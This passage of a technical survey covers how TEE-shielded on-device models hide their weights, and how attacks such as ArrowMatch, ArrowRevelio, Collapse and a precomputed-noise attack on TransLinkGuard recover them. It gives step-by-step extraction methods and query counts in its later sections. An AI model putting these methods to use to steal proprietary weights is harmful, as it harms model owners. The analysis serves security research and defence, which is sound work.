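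One remedy is to freeze the exposed layers at their public values and train only the shielded ones. eNNclave, a 2020 design, does this with a public backbone on the GPU and a private last layer in the TEE. But a frozen backbone may suit the new task poorly, and a few trainable layers at the end can't always make up for it. When Zhang and colleagues tested eNNclave on their models and datasets, its accuracy was on average 34% lower. TEESlice also leaves the public backbone unchanged, but spreads private modules along its whole length to recover the lost accuracy.

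## Hiding values with random masks, and what can be proved

Freezing the backbone at its public values makes the offloaded weights safe to expose, but the numbers passed between the TEE and the GPU can still reveal the private weights. Suppose a private module in the TEE multiplies its two inputs by secret weights and adds the results. The GPU supplies the inputs and receives the sum. If the inputs (1, 2) give 8 and the inputs (2, 1) give 7, the weights must be 2 and 3. The same method works on a larger module but needs more examples.

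TEESlice therefore adds secret random numbers, called a mask, to everything the TEE sends to the GPU. The method comes from Slalom, and its security proof is short enough to give in full.

### The one-time mask

Slalom keeps the non-linear layers in the TEE and sends every linear layer to the GPU. Here *g* is a linear layer whose weights the GPU has, and *h* is the input that the TEE must hide. All arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, so numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1 and then wrap around.

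1. Before any input arrives, the TEE draws a random mask *r*, with one number for each entry of *h*, and computes *g(r)*.
2. When *h* is ready, the TEE sends *h + r* to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns *g(h + r)*.
4. Because *g* is linear, this equals *g(h) + g(r)*. The TEE subtracts *g(r)* and has *g(h)*.

With *p* = 97, *h* = (3, 5), weights (2, 4) and *r* = (50, 90), the TEE sends the GPU (53, 95). The GPU computes 2 × 53 + 4 × 95 = 486 and returns the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 1. The TEE has already computed *g(r)* = 460, which has remainder 72. It subtracts 72 from 1, adds 97 because the result is negative, and gets 26, the correct value of 2 × 3 + 4 × 5.

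The GPU has received (53, 95). If *h* had been (10, 20), the mask (43, 75) would have produced the same message. For every possible *h*, exactly one mask produces (53, 95). The TEE draws each of the 97² = 9,409 possible masks with equal probability, so every *h* leads to this message with probability 1/9,409. The attacker therefore learns nothing about *h* from the message, however much computing power they have. The GPU's reply doesn't help either, because the GPU calculated it from the message and from weights it already had.

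The TEE draws a new mask for each layer, so the GPU receives one list of random numbers after another. A real network needs millions of random numbers per picture, so Slalom generates them from a short secret seed with a cipher. This means the hiding is no longer perfect, but Tramèr and Boneh prove that anyone who could distinguish two inputs from the traffic could also distinguish the cipher's output from true randomness.

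Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom to protect users' data from a cloud company that already has the model, and Slalom doesn't hide the weights from the GPU. TEESlice uses the same mask to protect the model instead. Its backbone is public, so a simulator could look up the backbone's weights, replace the traffic with random numbers and query the black box for the label. The simulator would also need a list of the private modules. Li and colleagues explain that TEESlice removes some of these modules during training, so which ones remain depends on the private data. The owner would therefore have to list the modules' layout as leakage.

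### What the proof requires

The TEE can use each mask only once. If it sends *h + r* and later *h′ + r*, the attacker subtracts one message from the other and gets *h − h′*. An attacker who knows *h* can also work out *r* and then *h′*.

The correct result must be smaller than *p* (or, if it can be negative, lie in a known range of *p* integers). With *p* = 97, a true result of 110 would come back as 13. Neural networks use fractions, so Slalom multiplies weights and inputs by 256 and rounds them to whole numbers. A weight of 0.3 becomes 77, an input of 1.5 becomes 384, and their product, scaled back down, is 0.451 instead of 0.45. Tramèr and Boneh set *p* to 2²⁴ − 3, about 16.8 million, and the rounding lowered their networks' accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

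The proof would fail for real numbers, because no probability distribution makes them all equally likely. If the mask were a random number between 0 and 100 and the sum did not wrap around, a masked value of 103 would reveal to the GPU that *h* was at least 3.

Masking also requires calculating *g(r)* where the attacker can't see *r*. If the TEE does this, it needs as many multiplications as it would for *g(h)*, so masking moves the work to idle time without reducing it. Tramèr and Boneh recommend this approach for data that arrives irregularly but needs fast processing.

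The TEE can regenerate *r* from the seed, but it has to store *g(r)*. For VGG16 this is 13.6 million numbers per picture, or about 54 MB at four bytes each, so preparing for 1,000 pictures would take about 54 GB. Slalom encrypts these values and keeps them in ordinary memory or on disk. A model owner could compute them in a data centre instead, but the phone would have to download them.

With the preparation done, Slalom was 13 times faster than the enclave alone at running VGG16. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, TEESlice averaged about 18 times the speed of full shielding. A faster GPU would hardly improve on this, since the GPU's work took less than 3% of TEESlice's running time. The private modules took 40%, moving data 36% and the non-linear layers 21%.

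### Checking the GPU's results

Masked traffic stays random even if the GPU returns false results, because the next mask covers whatever the TEE computes from them. An attacker could still probe the private modules by adding errors to a layer's result and watching how the final label changes.

Freivalds' algorithm, which compares *y·s* with *x·(Ws)* for a secret random *s*, catches nearly all such errors. Suppose the layer in the example has a second output with weights (1, 3), so the correct result for (3, 5) is (26, 18). The TEE has chosen *s* = (10, 20) and stored *Ws*, which is (40, 3) modulo 97. Both sides equal 38 modulo 97. If the attacker changes the 26 to 27, *y·s* becomes 48 and the check fails.

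If the attacker adds an error *e* to the result, the false result passes only if *e·s* = 0. At least one entry of *e* isn't zero, and whatever the other entries of *s* are, exactly one value of the matching entry of *s* makes the sum zero. The attacker doesn't know *s*, so their chance of success is at most one divided by the number of values the TEE chose each entry from, here 1 in 97.

Slalom draws each entry of *s* from about a million values and runs the check twice with different draws. A false result then has about a one in a trillion chance of passing per layer, or less than 1 in 22 billion for a network of 50 layers. The TEE can reuse *s* for every picture because it never sends *s* to the GPU. The check also lets the TEE store *Ws* instead of *W*, which reduced VGG16's memory footprint in the enclave from 550 MB to 36 MB.

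### Precomputed noise in language models

Masks add much more overhead for a language model, which needs a new set for every token. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured this overhead in LLaMA-3 8B for the last matrix in each layer's feed-forward block, which has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs. They compared fresh masks, whose effect the TEE calculates on the spot, with a shortcut. In the shortcut, the TEE prepares ten masks *n₁* to *n₁₀* and their products with the weights once. It then makes each "new" mask by adding the ten in random proportions, and gets its product with the weights by adding the stored products in the same proportions.

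| | Fresh masks | Ten stored masks, remixed |
|---|---|---|
| TEE memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| TEE computing time per layer | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Wait for the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.6 s |
| Tokens per second, eight prompts at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

The shortcut breaks the proof because most masks can no longer occur. Suppose the TEE in the small example stores only one mask, (50, 90), and multiplies it by a new random number each time. For every multiple of that mask, 90 times the first entry minus 50 times the second is zero. An attacker who applies this formula to a masked message cancels the mask, and for *h* = (3, 5) gets 90 × 3 − 50 × 5 = 20 every time. This gives the attacker an exact equation about *h*, though not all of *h*. With ten stored masks and 14,336 inputs, the attacker gets 14,326 such equations.

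Saini and colleagues used this against TransLinkGuard, a design that stores a language model's weights on the GPU with the rows in a secret order. The TEE has to put the inputs into the same order before the GPU can use them. The GPU already knows these inputs, so it could match them up and discover the order if the TEE didn't mask them first. The attack takes two steps:

1. The attacker gives the TEE a list of zeros as the layer's input. The TEE returns a bare mask, with its entries in the secret order. After slightly more than ten rounds, the attacker has enough masks to calculate the formulas that cancel all of them.
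2. The attacker sends a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, cancels the mask and sees where the 1 has gone. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole order.

For LLaMA-3 8B, the attack needed 14,346 queries and about six minutes per layer. For a model with 405 billion weights, it took about 100 minutes per layer. The reconstructed LLaMA model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran at full GPU speed, 240 tokens a second instead of 18. Unlike most attacks on disguised weights, the attack doesn't need a public backbone. Storing more masks, or mixing a random subset of them each time, only slowed the attack.

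Saini and colleagues attacked a version of TransLinkGuard that they built themselves. In their summary of TransLinkGuard, they describe its mask as a one-time pad, but they argue that an efficient implementation for large models would have to use the shortcut. The attack also requires the owner to break the protocol by sending zeros, so a purely passive attacker couldn't carry it out.

Their second attack targets a shortcut that SOTER does use. SOTER checks the GPU by mixing test inputs with known answers into the real data, and it makes every test from ten stored ones. By comparing two batches of traffic, an attacker can find the ten-dimensional space that contains all the tests, then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. Freivalds' check avoids this problem because its secret never leaves the TEE.

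Preparing single-use masks in idle time, as Slalom does, would also resist the first attack. But at 70 ms per layer, eight hours of preparation would cover only about 13,000 tokens for this one matrix in each of the 32 layers, and the results would take up nearly 7 GB.

### Masking the weights

The one-time mask hides what the TEE sends to the GPU, but the GPU still needs the unmasked weights, so an owner who wants to offload private weights must mask them too. The TEE could add a matrix *R* of uniformly random numbers to *W* and give the GPU *W + R*. This sum reveals nothing about *W*, by the same counting argument as before. Knowing the public backbone doesn't help an attacker, because subtracting the public weights leaves the private difference plus *R*, which is still uniformly random.

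If the TEE masks the input as well, the GPU returns

(*h + r*)(*W + R*) = *hW + rW* + (*h + r*)*R*

The TEE can calculate *rW* in advance, but not (*h + r*)*R*, because that depends on the input. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this term takes a million multiplications, the same number as *hW*, so using the GPU saves the TEE no multiplications. Zhou and colleagues call this construction self-defeating for that reason. Most designers instead choose a mask with a simple structure, such as a sparse or low-rank matrix, which takes less computation to remove but is easier to attack.

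### Amulet's proof

Mao and colleagues try to avoid removing the masks after each layer. In Amulet, the TEE picks secret random matrices *Q₀*, *Q₁*, *Q₂*, …, and replaces the first layer's weights *W₁* with *Q₀⁻¹W₁Q₁* and the second layer's *W₂* with *Q₁⁻¹W₂Q₂*. If the input arrives as *xQ₀*, the first disguised layer turns it into *xW₁Q₁*, because *Q₀* and its inverse cancel. The *Q₁⁻¹* in the second layer then cancels *Q₁* in the same way, so the TEE is needed only at the start and the end.

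The ReLU between the layers doesn't work on mixed-up numbers, so Amulet gives the GPU extra matrices that turn the mixture into a shuffled list. Each true value appears in the list several times, multiplied by different positive factors. Since a positive factor doesn't change a number's sign, the GPU can apply ReLU to the list and then restore the mixture. The disguised models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones, and ran 8 to 9 times faster than models run entirely inside the TEE.

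Mao and colleagues present three theorems stating that the attacker's observations have zero mutual information with the secrets, so the observations don't change the probability of any possible secret. Two of the theorems cover the weights of a single linear layer when the attacker sees one disguised copy of them over any number of inferences. The third covers the values that enter a non-linear layer in one inference. They conclude that the disguised model reveals no more than a label-only black box. They compared the statistics of the weights before and after the disguise, but didn't test an extraction attack.

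The proofs have a gap. For the weights, they show that any *W* of the same rank could have produced the disguised matrix with suitable *Q*s. But the disguised matrix reveals no information about *W* only if every *W* is equally likely to have produced it. Consider a layer with a single weight *w*, disguised as *ws/q*, where *s* and *q* are random numbers between −1 and 1, as in Amulet. A disguised value of 50 is possible whether *w* is 10 or 0.1, but it is 100 times as likely if *w* is 10. Doing the arithmetic modulo a prime would fix this for a single square layer of full rank.

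The theorem about non-linear layers has a more serious problem. The GPU can count the positive numbers in the shuffled list to find what share of the layer's true values are positive, so it gets information that the theorem rules out. For GELU, the smoother alternative to ReLU in many language models, one of the factors is exactly 1, so the list contains the true values themselves, in random order.

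The extra matrices also reveal much of the *Q*s. To build one, the TEE multiplies every entry in a column of *Q₁⁻¹* by every entry in a column of secret positive numbers. Suppose these columns are (1, 3) and (0.2, 0.5). The GPU then receives the column (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 1.5). The last two numbers are three times the first two, so the attacker learns that the column of *Q₁⁻¹* is a multiple of (1, 3). The TEE shuffles the finished columns, but this only hides their order. An attacker who recovers the columns this way for the matrices on both sides of a layer can cancel most of the disguise, leaving *W* with its rows and columns reordered and rescaled, which protects it much less.

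Even if all three theorems were correct, they wouldn't show that the disguised model is useless to a thief. The disguised layers form a working network, and the thief lacks only the keys for its input and output. For a classifier that processes one colour picture at a time and has ten classes, the keys are a 3-by-3 matrix and a 10-by-10 matrix, which together hold 109 numbers, compared with about 11 million weights in ResNet18. The matrices for the non-linear layers don't depend on the input, so the thief could record one set, reuse it for every picture, and try to learn the 109 missing numbers from labelled examples. A proof about the weights of separate layers doesn't rule out this attack, because the thief wants the function that the layers compute together.

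### Trapdoored matrices

The additive mask *R* would be practical if the TEE could multiply by it quickly and it looked random to everyone else. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) defines trapdoored matrices as matrices that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones, but that can be multiplied by a vector quickly with a secret key.

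*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) credits the technique to two teams, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, and Braverman and Newman. Their constructions rely on learning parity with noise, the assumption that it is hard to recover a secret from noisy equations about it. One possible mask is the sum of a secret low-rank matrix and a secret sparse one, which looks random for suitable sizes if the assumption holds. For illustration, if both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the first has rank 100, and 5% of the second's entries are nonzero, multiplying a vector by the mask takes 250,000 multiplications instead of a million.

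In the small example, let *R* = (60, 70). The GPU holds *W + R* = (62, 74), receives (53, 95) and returns 34. The TEE subtracts *rW*, which is 72, and (*h + r*)*R*, which is 33, and again gets 26. If *R* came from a trapdoored family, the TEE could get the 33 with little computation. A simulator could then give the attacker a random matrix in place of *W + R*, and any attack that could distinguish the two would break the underlying assumption. Extra copies of the same weights under independent masks wouldn't help the attacker, because each would look like a new random matrix.

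The TEE still has to prepare *rW* for every inference. *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices* (Braverman and Newman, 2025) defines a second tool for this, called trapdoored vectors. This is a generator that quickly produces masks and their products with a given matrix, and the masks must look random even to an attacker who sees many of them. The ten remixed masks in Saini and colleagues' test serve the same purpose but fail this requirement, because an attacker can recognise them after about ten samples.

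The protection these tools give depends on an unproven assumption and on sizes large enough for it to hold, and larger sizes make the mask slower to remove. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* describes the multiplication time as near-linear, so it grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. Braverman and Newman call the strongest version of this a plausible conjecture, with time proportional to the number of inputs apart from logarithmic factors, and they find the time for trapdoored vectors less clear. The TEE would still have to exchange data with the GPU at every layer and do all its arithmetic modulo *p*.

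A design like Amulet's would need a matrix that is fast to apply and to undo. *Trapdoored Clifford Operators and Applications* (2026) extends the technique to invertible matrices, with a key that speeds up multiplication by the matrix and by its inverse. *Optimal Marginal Mixing* studies a simpler candidate, a secret sequence of steps that each add a multiple of one number in the list to another. Undoing the steps means running them backwards, which takes the same amount of computation. But it is still a conjecture that a short sequence of these steps looks random.

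## Disguising trained weights with permutations, scaling and structured masks

Published on-device systems use simpler disguises than trapdoored matrices. The TEE reorders the weights, rescales them or adds a mask that it can remove quickly, and the GPU multiplies by the disguised weights. Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published schemes use only four such operations between them, and that a single attack defeats all four together.

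### Four cheap operations

In a linear layer *y = xW*, each column of *W* holds the weights for one output. BERT-Base, a small language model, has many layers with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, each requiring 589,824 multiplications per input vector. The TEE can remove any of the four disguises from the GPU's result, *z*, with far less arithmetic.

| Operation | Matrix on the GPU | How the TEE recovers *xW* | TEE arithmetic per input | Schemes with only this operation |
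|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column permutation | *WΠ* | *zΠ⁻¹* | None, only copying | TransLinkGuard |
| Column scaling | *WD* | *zD⁻¹* | 768 divisions | TSQP, SOTER |
| Sparse mask | *W + S* | *z − xS* | One multiplication per changed weight | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask | *W + ABᵀ* | *z − (xA)Bᵀ* | 3,072 multiplications at rank 2 | LoRO |

*Π* puts the columns in a secret order, and *D* multiplies each column by its own secret number. *S* is zero almost everywhere. *A* and *B* each have *r* columns, where *r* is the rank, so every column of the mask *ABᵀ* is a linear combination of the *r* columns of *A*.

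*TransLinkGuard* (2024) permutes each layer's weights in its own secret order, so an attacker who copies the weights from the GPU gets layers that don't fit together.

TSQP protects quantized models, which store their weights as small whole numbers plus scale factors. It divides the weights by a secret scale and trains the victim model to be dissimilar, presumably to the public backbone. NNSplitter uses reinforcement learning to pick important weights, then replaces them with random values and keeps the originals in the TEE. It changes only about 0.002% of the weights, or 12 in a 768-by-768 matrix.

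Xiong, Sun and colleagues, in *LoRO* (2025), add a low-rank mask that alters every weight. Four of the five had earlier helped design TSQP, but here they present an attack that exploits how closely the weights in existing schemes resemble public ones, and propose LoRO as the replacement. The paper reports that surrogates reached 0.94 times the baseline accuracy against LoRO, compared with at least 3.37 times against earlier schemes. It puts LoRO's latency at 1.49 times that of normal inference, and full shielding's at 112 times.

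Of the seven, only ArrowCloak combines several operations. It scales each column, adds a different multiple of the same secret vector *v* to each, and reorders the columns.

### One formula for every combination

A designer might hope to gain security by applying the operations repeatedly in some complicated order. Zhou and colleagues proved that any such combination, if it stays cheap, has the form

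(*W + S + L*) *D Π*

where *L* is a low-rank mask. Suppose that the TEE reorders the columns, adds a low-rank mask *L₁*, scales the columns and then adds a sparse mask *S₁*. The GPU receives

(*WΠ + L₁*)*D₁ + S₁* = *WΠD₁ + L₁D₁ + S₁*

Reordering columns and then scaling them gives the same result as scaling them first, with the scale factors rearranged to match. So *ΠD₁* = *DΠ* for some other diagonal matrix *D*, and the expression becomes

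*WDΠ + L₁D₁ + S₁* = (*W + S₁*(*DΠ*)⁻¹ + *L₁D₁*(*DΠ*)⁻¹) *DΠ*

Scaling and reordering the columns of a sparse matrix doesn't change how many nonzero entries it has, and doing the same to a low-rank matrix doesn't change its rank. The second term in the brackets is therefore still a sparse mask, and the third is still a low-rank one. Longer sequences of these operations reduce in the same way, because two reorderings combine into one, as do two scalings, and the rank of the sum of two low-rank masks is at most the sum of their ranks.

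ArrowCloak fits the formula with *S* = 0 and a mask of rank one. Zhou and colleagues call the formula the "security boundary" of the four operations, meaning the most secure scheme those operations can produce. The algebra shows that every scheme in the table is a special case of the formula, but not that adding another operation makes a scheme harder to break.

### What the composition theorem guarantees

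Zhou and colleagues address that question in a theorem about applying one operation after another. The TEE recovers the exact result by undoing the operations in reverse order, and its overhead is the sum of theirs. The combination is also no easier to break in the extraction game than either operation alone, but only under a certain condition.

The condition is that, for each of the two operations, an efficient simulator can turn the attacker's view of that operation alone into a view of the combination. The simulated view must have exactly the same distribution as a real view of the combination, with the same number of labelled examples and disguised copies. Any attack on the combination would then work just as well against either operation alone.

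The condition holds for a permutation followed by scaling, provided the secrets are independent and every column's scale factor has the same distribution. Someone who has *WΠ* can multiply its columns by random numbers, and someone who has *WD* can shuffle its columns. ArrowCloak is less straightforward, because its vector *v* is a random mixture of the victim's columns. Someone who has only the scaled columns has no obvious way to produce the same mixture of the unscaled ones.

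Even where the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that a combination is at least as strong as its strongest part, so the combination may still be weak if all the parts are weak.

### The direction of a column

Think of a column as an arrow. Scaling changes its length but not its direction, and attackers can compare directions using the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(*u*, *w*) = *u·w* / (|*u*| |*w*|)

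Suppose a victim column is (3, 4) and the corresponding column of the public backbone is (3.1, 3.9). Their cosine is 0.9996. If the TEE doubles the victim column to (6, 8), the cosine is still 0.9996. Two unrelated columns of 768 random numbers usually have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07, so the right match is easy to identify.

Reordering the columns doesn't change their directions. NNSplitter's sparse mask changes about 12 weights in the matrix, so it leaves at least 756 of the 768 columns unchanged.

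A low-rank mask does change the columns' directions. Suppose the victim column is (3, 4, 1), the public one is (3.1, 3.9, 1.1), and the TEE adds 50 times the vector (0, 0, 1) to the victim column. The GPU receives (3, 4, 51), whose cosine with the public column is only 0.31. But every column's mask lies along the same line. An attacker who knows that line can ignore the third number in both columns, and the cosine of what remains is 0.9996 again. A real mask doesn't line up with a single coordinate, but the attacker can still subtract the part of each column that lies along the mask's directions. A rank-2 mask leaves 766 of the 768 dimensions unchanged.

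### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned this weakness into an attack called ArrowMatch. The attacker matches each exposed column to the public column with the most similar direction, which undoes the permutation. The attacker then queries the victim for labels and uses them to adjust the length of each column.

Wang, Dong and colleagues tested the attack on four language models, seven datasets and five disguises. The surrogates were about as accurate as they would have been with no protection, and the attack recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. Huang and colleagues classify ArrowMatch as an attack on a running model, but it needs only one copy of the disguised weights and some labels.

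The same paper proposed ArrowCloak, which uses a shared vector *v* to change each column's direction. It increased the distance between matching directions more than 900-fold and resisted ArrowMatch 6.5 times better than the best earlier scheme. On an SGX machine, its total overhead was 2.83 times lower than that of full shielding. The security figures measure resistance to an attack that compares columns one at a time, so they don't cover an attacker who removes *v* first.

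Wang, Dong and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as learning with errors (LWE). This is a standard problem in cryptography, in which the attacker must find a secret from linear equations that contain small random errors and wrap around at a fixed number. They wrote

*W*(public) = *W*(exposed) · *K* + [*W*(public) − *W*(victim)]

and treated *K*, the matrix that undoes the disguise, as the secret and the changes from fine-tuning as the errors. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* identifies three flaws in this argument:

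- **The argument runs the wrong way.** Writing ArrowCloak as an LWE problem would at most show that anyone who can solve LWE can break ArrowCloak. A security proof has to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can solve LWE.
- **The arithmetic doesn't match.** LWE uses whole numbers, so Wang, Dong and colleagues multiplied each matrix by a large constant and rounded it. If the constant is 256, then 0.5 × 0.5 becomes 128 × 128 = 16,384, while the 0.25 on the other side of the equation becomes 64.
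- **The numbers have the wrong distribution.** The standard problem requires uniformly random coefficients and independent errors. Here, both come from the victim's weights.

It also cites Chiang and colleagues' separate critique of the LWE argument, published in July 2026, which includes no attack on the scheme itself.

### Removing ArrowCloak's mask from a single copy

A flawed proof doesn't mean that a scheme is breakable, so *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* goes on to present an attack, ArrowRevelio. It needs no queries or labels, only the public backbone and one copy of the disguised weights:

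1. **Find the mask's direction.** Every exposed column contains some multiple of *v*, and *v* is long because it adds up many victim columns. The exposed columns therefore vary far more along *v* than in any other direction. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction of greatest variation. In tests on three models, it was never more than 0.032 degrees away from *v*.
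2. **Match the columns.** The attacker removes this direction from both the exposed and the public columns. They then look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.
3. **Rebuild the weights.** For each pair, the attacker finds the multiples of the public column and of *v* that together come closest to the exposed column. They subtract the part along *v* and divide by the scale. The result keeps the changes from fine-tuning, because it starts from the exposed column and not from the public one.

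The attack put 99.92 to 100% of the columns in their correct positions across six combinations of model and task. Three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the original models on 94.4 to 99.5% of test inputs. Attacking BERT took about 12 seconds.

The attacker must have the right backbone. With an independently pretrained GPT-2 model, the attack matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy was 52% accurate on a two-class task. An attacker can tell that a backbone is wrong because it produces no clear matches. The correct backbone scored 0.80 and the wrong one 0.01 on a measure of how far each column's best match beats its runner-up.

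An owner could use a mask of higher rank, which hides more dimensions of each column but takes the TEE longer to remove. The following results are for BERT on SST-2, a dataset for classifying sentences as positive or negative.

| Rank of the mask | TEE arithmetic, compared with doing the layers' multiplications itself | Columns matched | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.5% |
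| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.1% |

The copy becomes useless only at rank 512, where the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU. Even then, the attacker can match nearly every column using the 256 dimensions that the mask doesn't change. The copy fails because the attacker can't separate the victim's weights from the mask in the other 512 dimensions with only one disguised version of the weights.

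### How Collapse works

Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, fills in such missing dimensions by comparing several disguised copies of the same weights. It targets the general formula, with the same sparse mask in every copy but a new low-rank mask, scaling and column order in each. The numbers below are for a mask of rank 2 and a layer with 768 inputs and outputs.

To match columns between two copies, the attacker takes 32 columns from each and counts the independent directions among all 64. If both sets come from the same 32 victim columns, the count is 36, with 32 directions from the victim and two from each copy's mask. Scaling doesn't change the count. Each column in one set whose victim column isn't represented in the other raises the count by one.

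Two random sets of 80 columns rarely match perfectly, but they share about eight victim columns on average, which can give the attacker a starting point. The attacker swaps columns in one set and keeps the swaps that lower the count, until the sets match completely. To pair individual columns, they remove one from each set and check whether the rest still match. If so, the two removed columns came from the same victim column. They then add the remaining columns one pair at a time.

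The count must be accurate, so the weights need enough precision that rounding errors don't look like extra directions.

To remove the low-rank mask, the attacker takes four columns from one copy and the same four from another. Together they span eight directions, four from the victim and four from the two masks. Four other columns from both copies also span eight directions, with different ones from the victim but the same ones from the masks. The directions common to both groups therefore belong to the masks.

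The attacker repeats this with two more copies and gets four different mask directions. The first two copies reveal each victim column except in four dimensions, and the other two supply those four. Each column's scale differs between copies, so the attacker must also solve for the relative scale. That gives 768 equations with nine unknowns for each column.

The attacker now has the victim's columns with a sparse mask, in an unknown order and at unknown scales. Matching their directions with those of the public backbone's columns gives the order, as in ArrowMatch, and comparing lengths gives approximate scales. Weights that still differ unusually from their public counterparts probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the whole model on a labelled set at most 1% the size of the victim's training set.

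Zhou and colleagues checked each stage in three runs on BERT. The attack lined up every column correctly, recovered the low-rank mask almost perfectly and found 99.2% of the weights that the sparse mask had changed. The attack therefore didn't rely on fine-tuning to repair a poor reconstruction.

### Results against six disguises

The main experiment used BERT-Base, the image classifier ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models, the larger with 1.54 billion weights. It paired these models with four classification datasets, for ten combinations of model and task. The white-box attacker fine-tuned the victim model and the black-box attacker fine-tuned the public backbone, both using the same 1% of labelled data as Collapse.

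| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy, direct training | Average accuracy, Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four operations | 39.7% | 90.0% |
| Public backbone (black-box baseline) | 62.5% | – |
| Victim's weights (white-box baseline) | 91.1% | – |

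In all 60 cases, the surrogate came within three percentage points of the white-box baseline. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if it comes within five points of the victim. Their definition of a valid operation includes resistance to extraction, so by this standard the operations in the table aren't valid, and the composition theorem doesn't show that combining them is secure.

Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two between the schemes mean little. Collapse beat the white-box baseline in several cases. The gap of about 28 points between Collapse and the black box is far too large to be run-to-run variation, but a better black-box attack might narrow it. On SST-2, the black-box copy of the smaller Qwen model was 51% accurate, which is hardly better than guessing, although the attacker had about 670 labelled sentences.

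Zhou and colleagues' experiment tested only how each scheme transforms a matrix, which for TSQP means scaling. It left out TSQP's training for dissimilarity, which might make the victim's columns harder to match with public ones. They also name ArrowMatch as a baseline but don't include its scores in their main results, so it isn't clear how much Collapse improves on it against permutation and scaling.

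### Why new keys can help the attacker

Each change of keys gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same weights. With fixed keys, running the layer again would reveal nothing new about the weights unless the layer's true output leaked, because the attacker already has the disguised matrix and can multiply by it without the device.

One mask turns the victim column (3, 4, 1) into (3, 4, 51), and a later one turns it into (73, 4, 1). An attacker who has only the first copy and knows which coordinate the mask affects can read the 3 and the 4, but not the 1. With both copies, they can read the whole column. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing keys more often can make extraction easier.

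Masks of higher rank may not protect owners who change the mask. Against a fixed mask of rank 128, ArrowRevelio's stolen copy of BERT disagreed with the victim on 10% of inputs because part of each column was missing. If the owner changed the mask, an attacker could match each masked copy to the backbone as ArrowRevelio does, then combine the masked copies as Collapse does. This attack is untested, but the algebra of Collapse's second stage should still work at rank 128.

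The owner could also change the sparse mask each time. Zhou and colleagues outline how an attacker could respond but give no results. The attacker counts independent directions using small random sets of rows instead of whole columns. Sets that contain no changed weights give the usual count, while the others tend to give a higher one. After enough tests, the attacker can work out the mask from the positions that keep raising the count.

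Keeping the keys fixed doesn't make the schemes secure, because ArrowRevelio needs only one copy of ArrowCloak's weights, and ArrowMatch can undo a single permutation or scaling.

### Mixing the columns and rows

All four operations leave each exposed column tied to one victim column. Zhou and colleagues' proposed repair mixes columns in pairs, using small matrices such as

- *B* = [1, 2; 3, 7]
- *B⁻¹* = [7, −2; −3, 1]

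where the semicolon separates the rows. If the victim columns are (3, 4) and (4, −3), the GPU receives the first plus three times the second, which is (15, −5), and twice the first plus seven times the second, which is (34, −13). The cosine between (15, −5) and the public column (3.1, 3.9) is only 0.34. The TEE can undo the mixing cheaply, because each true output depends on just two of the GPU's outputs. For the first, it takes 7 × (15, −5) − 3 × (34, −13) = (3, 4).

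Mixing only the columns would allow an obvious attack. A layer with 768 columns has 294,528 possible pairs, so an attacker could check which pair of public columns best explains each exposed column. Zhou and colleagues therefore mix the rows as well. The TEE sends the GPU the mixed input *xM₁* and the weights *M₁⁻¹*(*W + S + L*)*M₂*. *M₁* cancels in the multiplication, and the TEE removes *M₂* and the masks afterwards.

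Against this scheme, Collapse produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.2% over nine of the ten combinations, about the same as the black-box baseline. Relative accuracy ranged from 0.78 for ViT-Base to 1.31 for the smaller Qwen model on SST-2. An attacker can always ignore the disguised weights and start from the backbone, so a score below 1.00 doesn't mean the scheme is safer than a black box. The 1.31 might mean that the disguised weights helped the attacker, or just that the baseline for that case was close to guessing.

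Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse with its original settings and didn't adapt it to the mixing. They acknowledge this limit, claim no formal guarantee, and leave attacks on the mixing matrices to future work. ArrowCloak passed a similar test against ArrowMatch before other researchers designed attacks for ArrowCloak.

In their prototype, one protected BERT block took 903 ms, compared with 923 ms for ArrowCloak. GPU computation took less than 5 ms of the 903 ms. Most of the rest was spent transferring data and recovering the results in the TEE, which ran Python code and communicated through sockets. The paper doesn't report a time for running the same block entirely in the TEE, so these timings don't show that offloading saved any time.

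### GroupCover and MirageNet

In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe a choice between fast but insecure schemes and schemes that offer security guarantees but are slow because the GPU must repeatedly communicate with the TEE. GroupCover and MirageNet, both designed for image networks, are attempts at a compromise.

GroupCover mixes groups of weight vectors through matrix multiplication, so that the vectors in a group hide one another. Zhou and colleagues accept that this hides more than scaling or reordering does, but they object that GroupCover groups vectors by the distances between them instead of at random. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so an attacker could calculate the distances in the public backbone and guess which vectors belong together. They didn't test this attack, and their experiments with Collapse don't include GroupCover.

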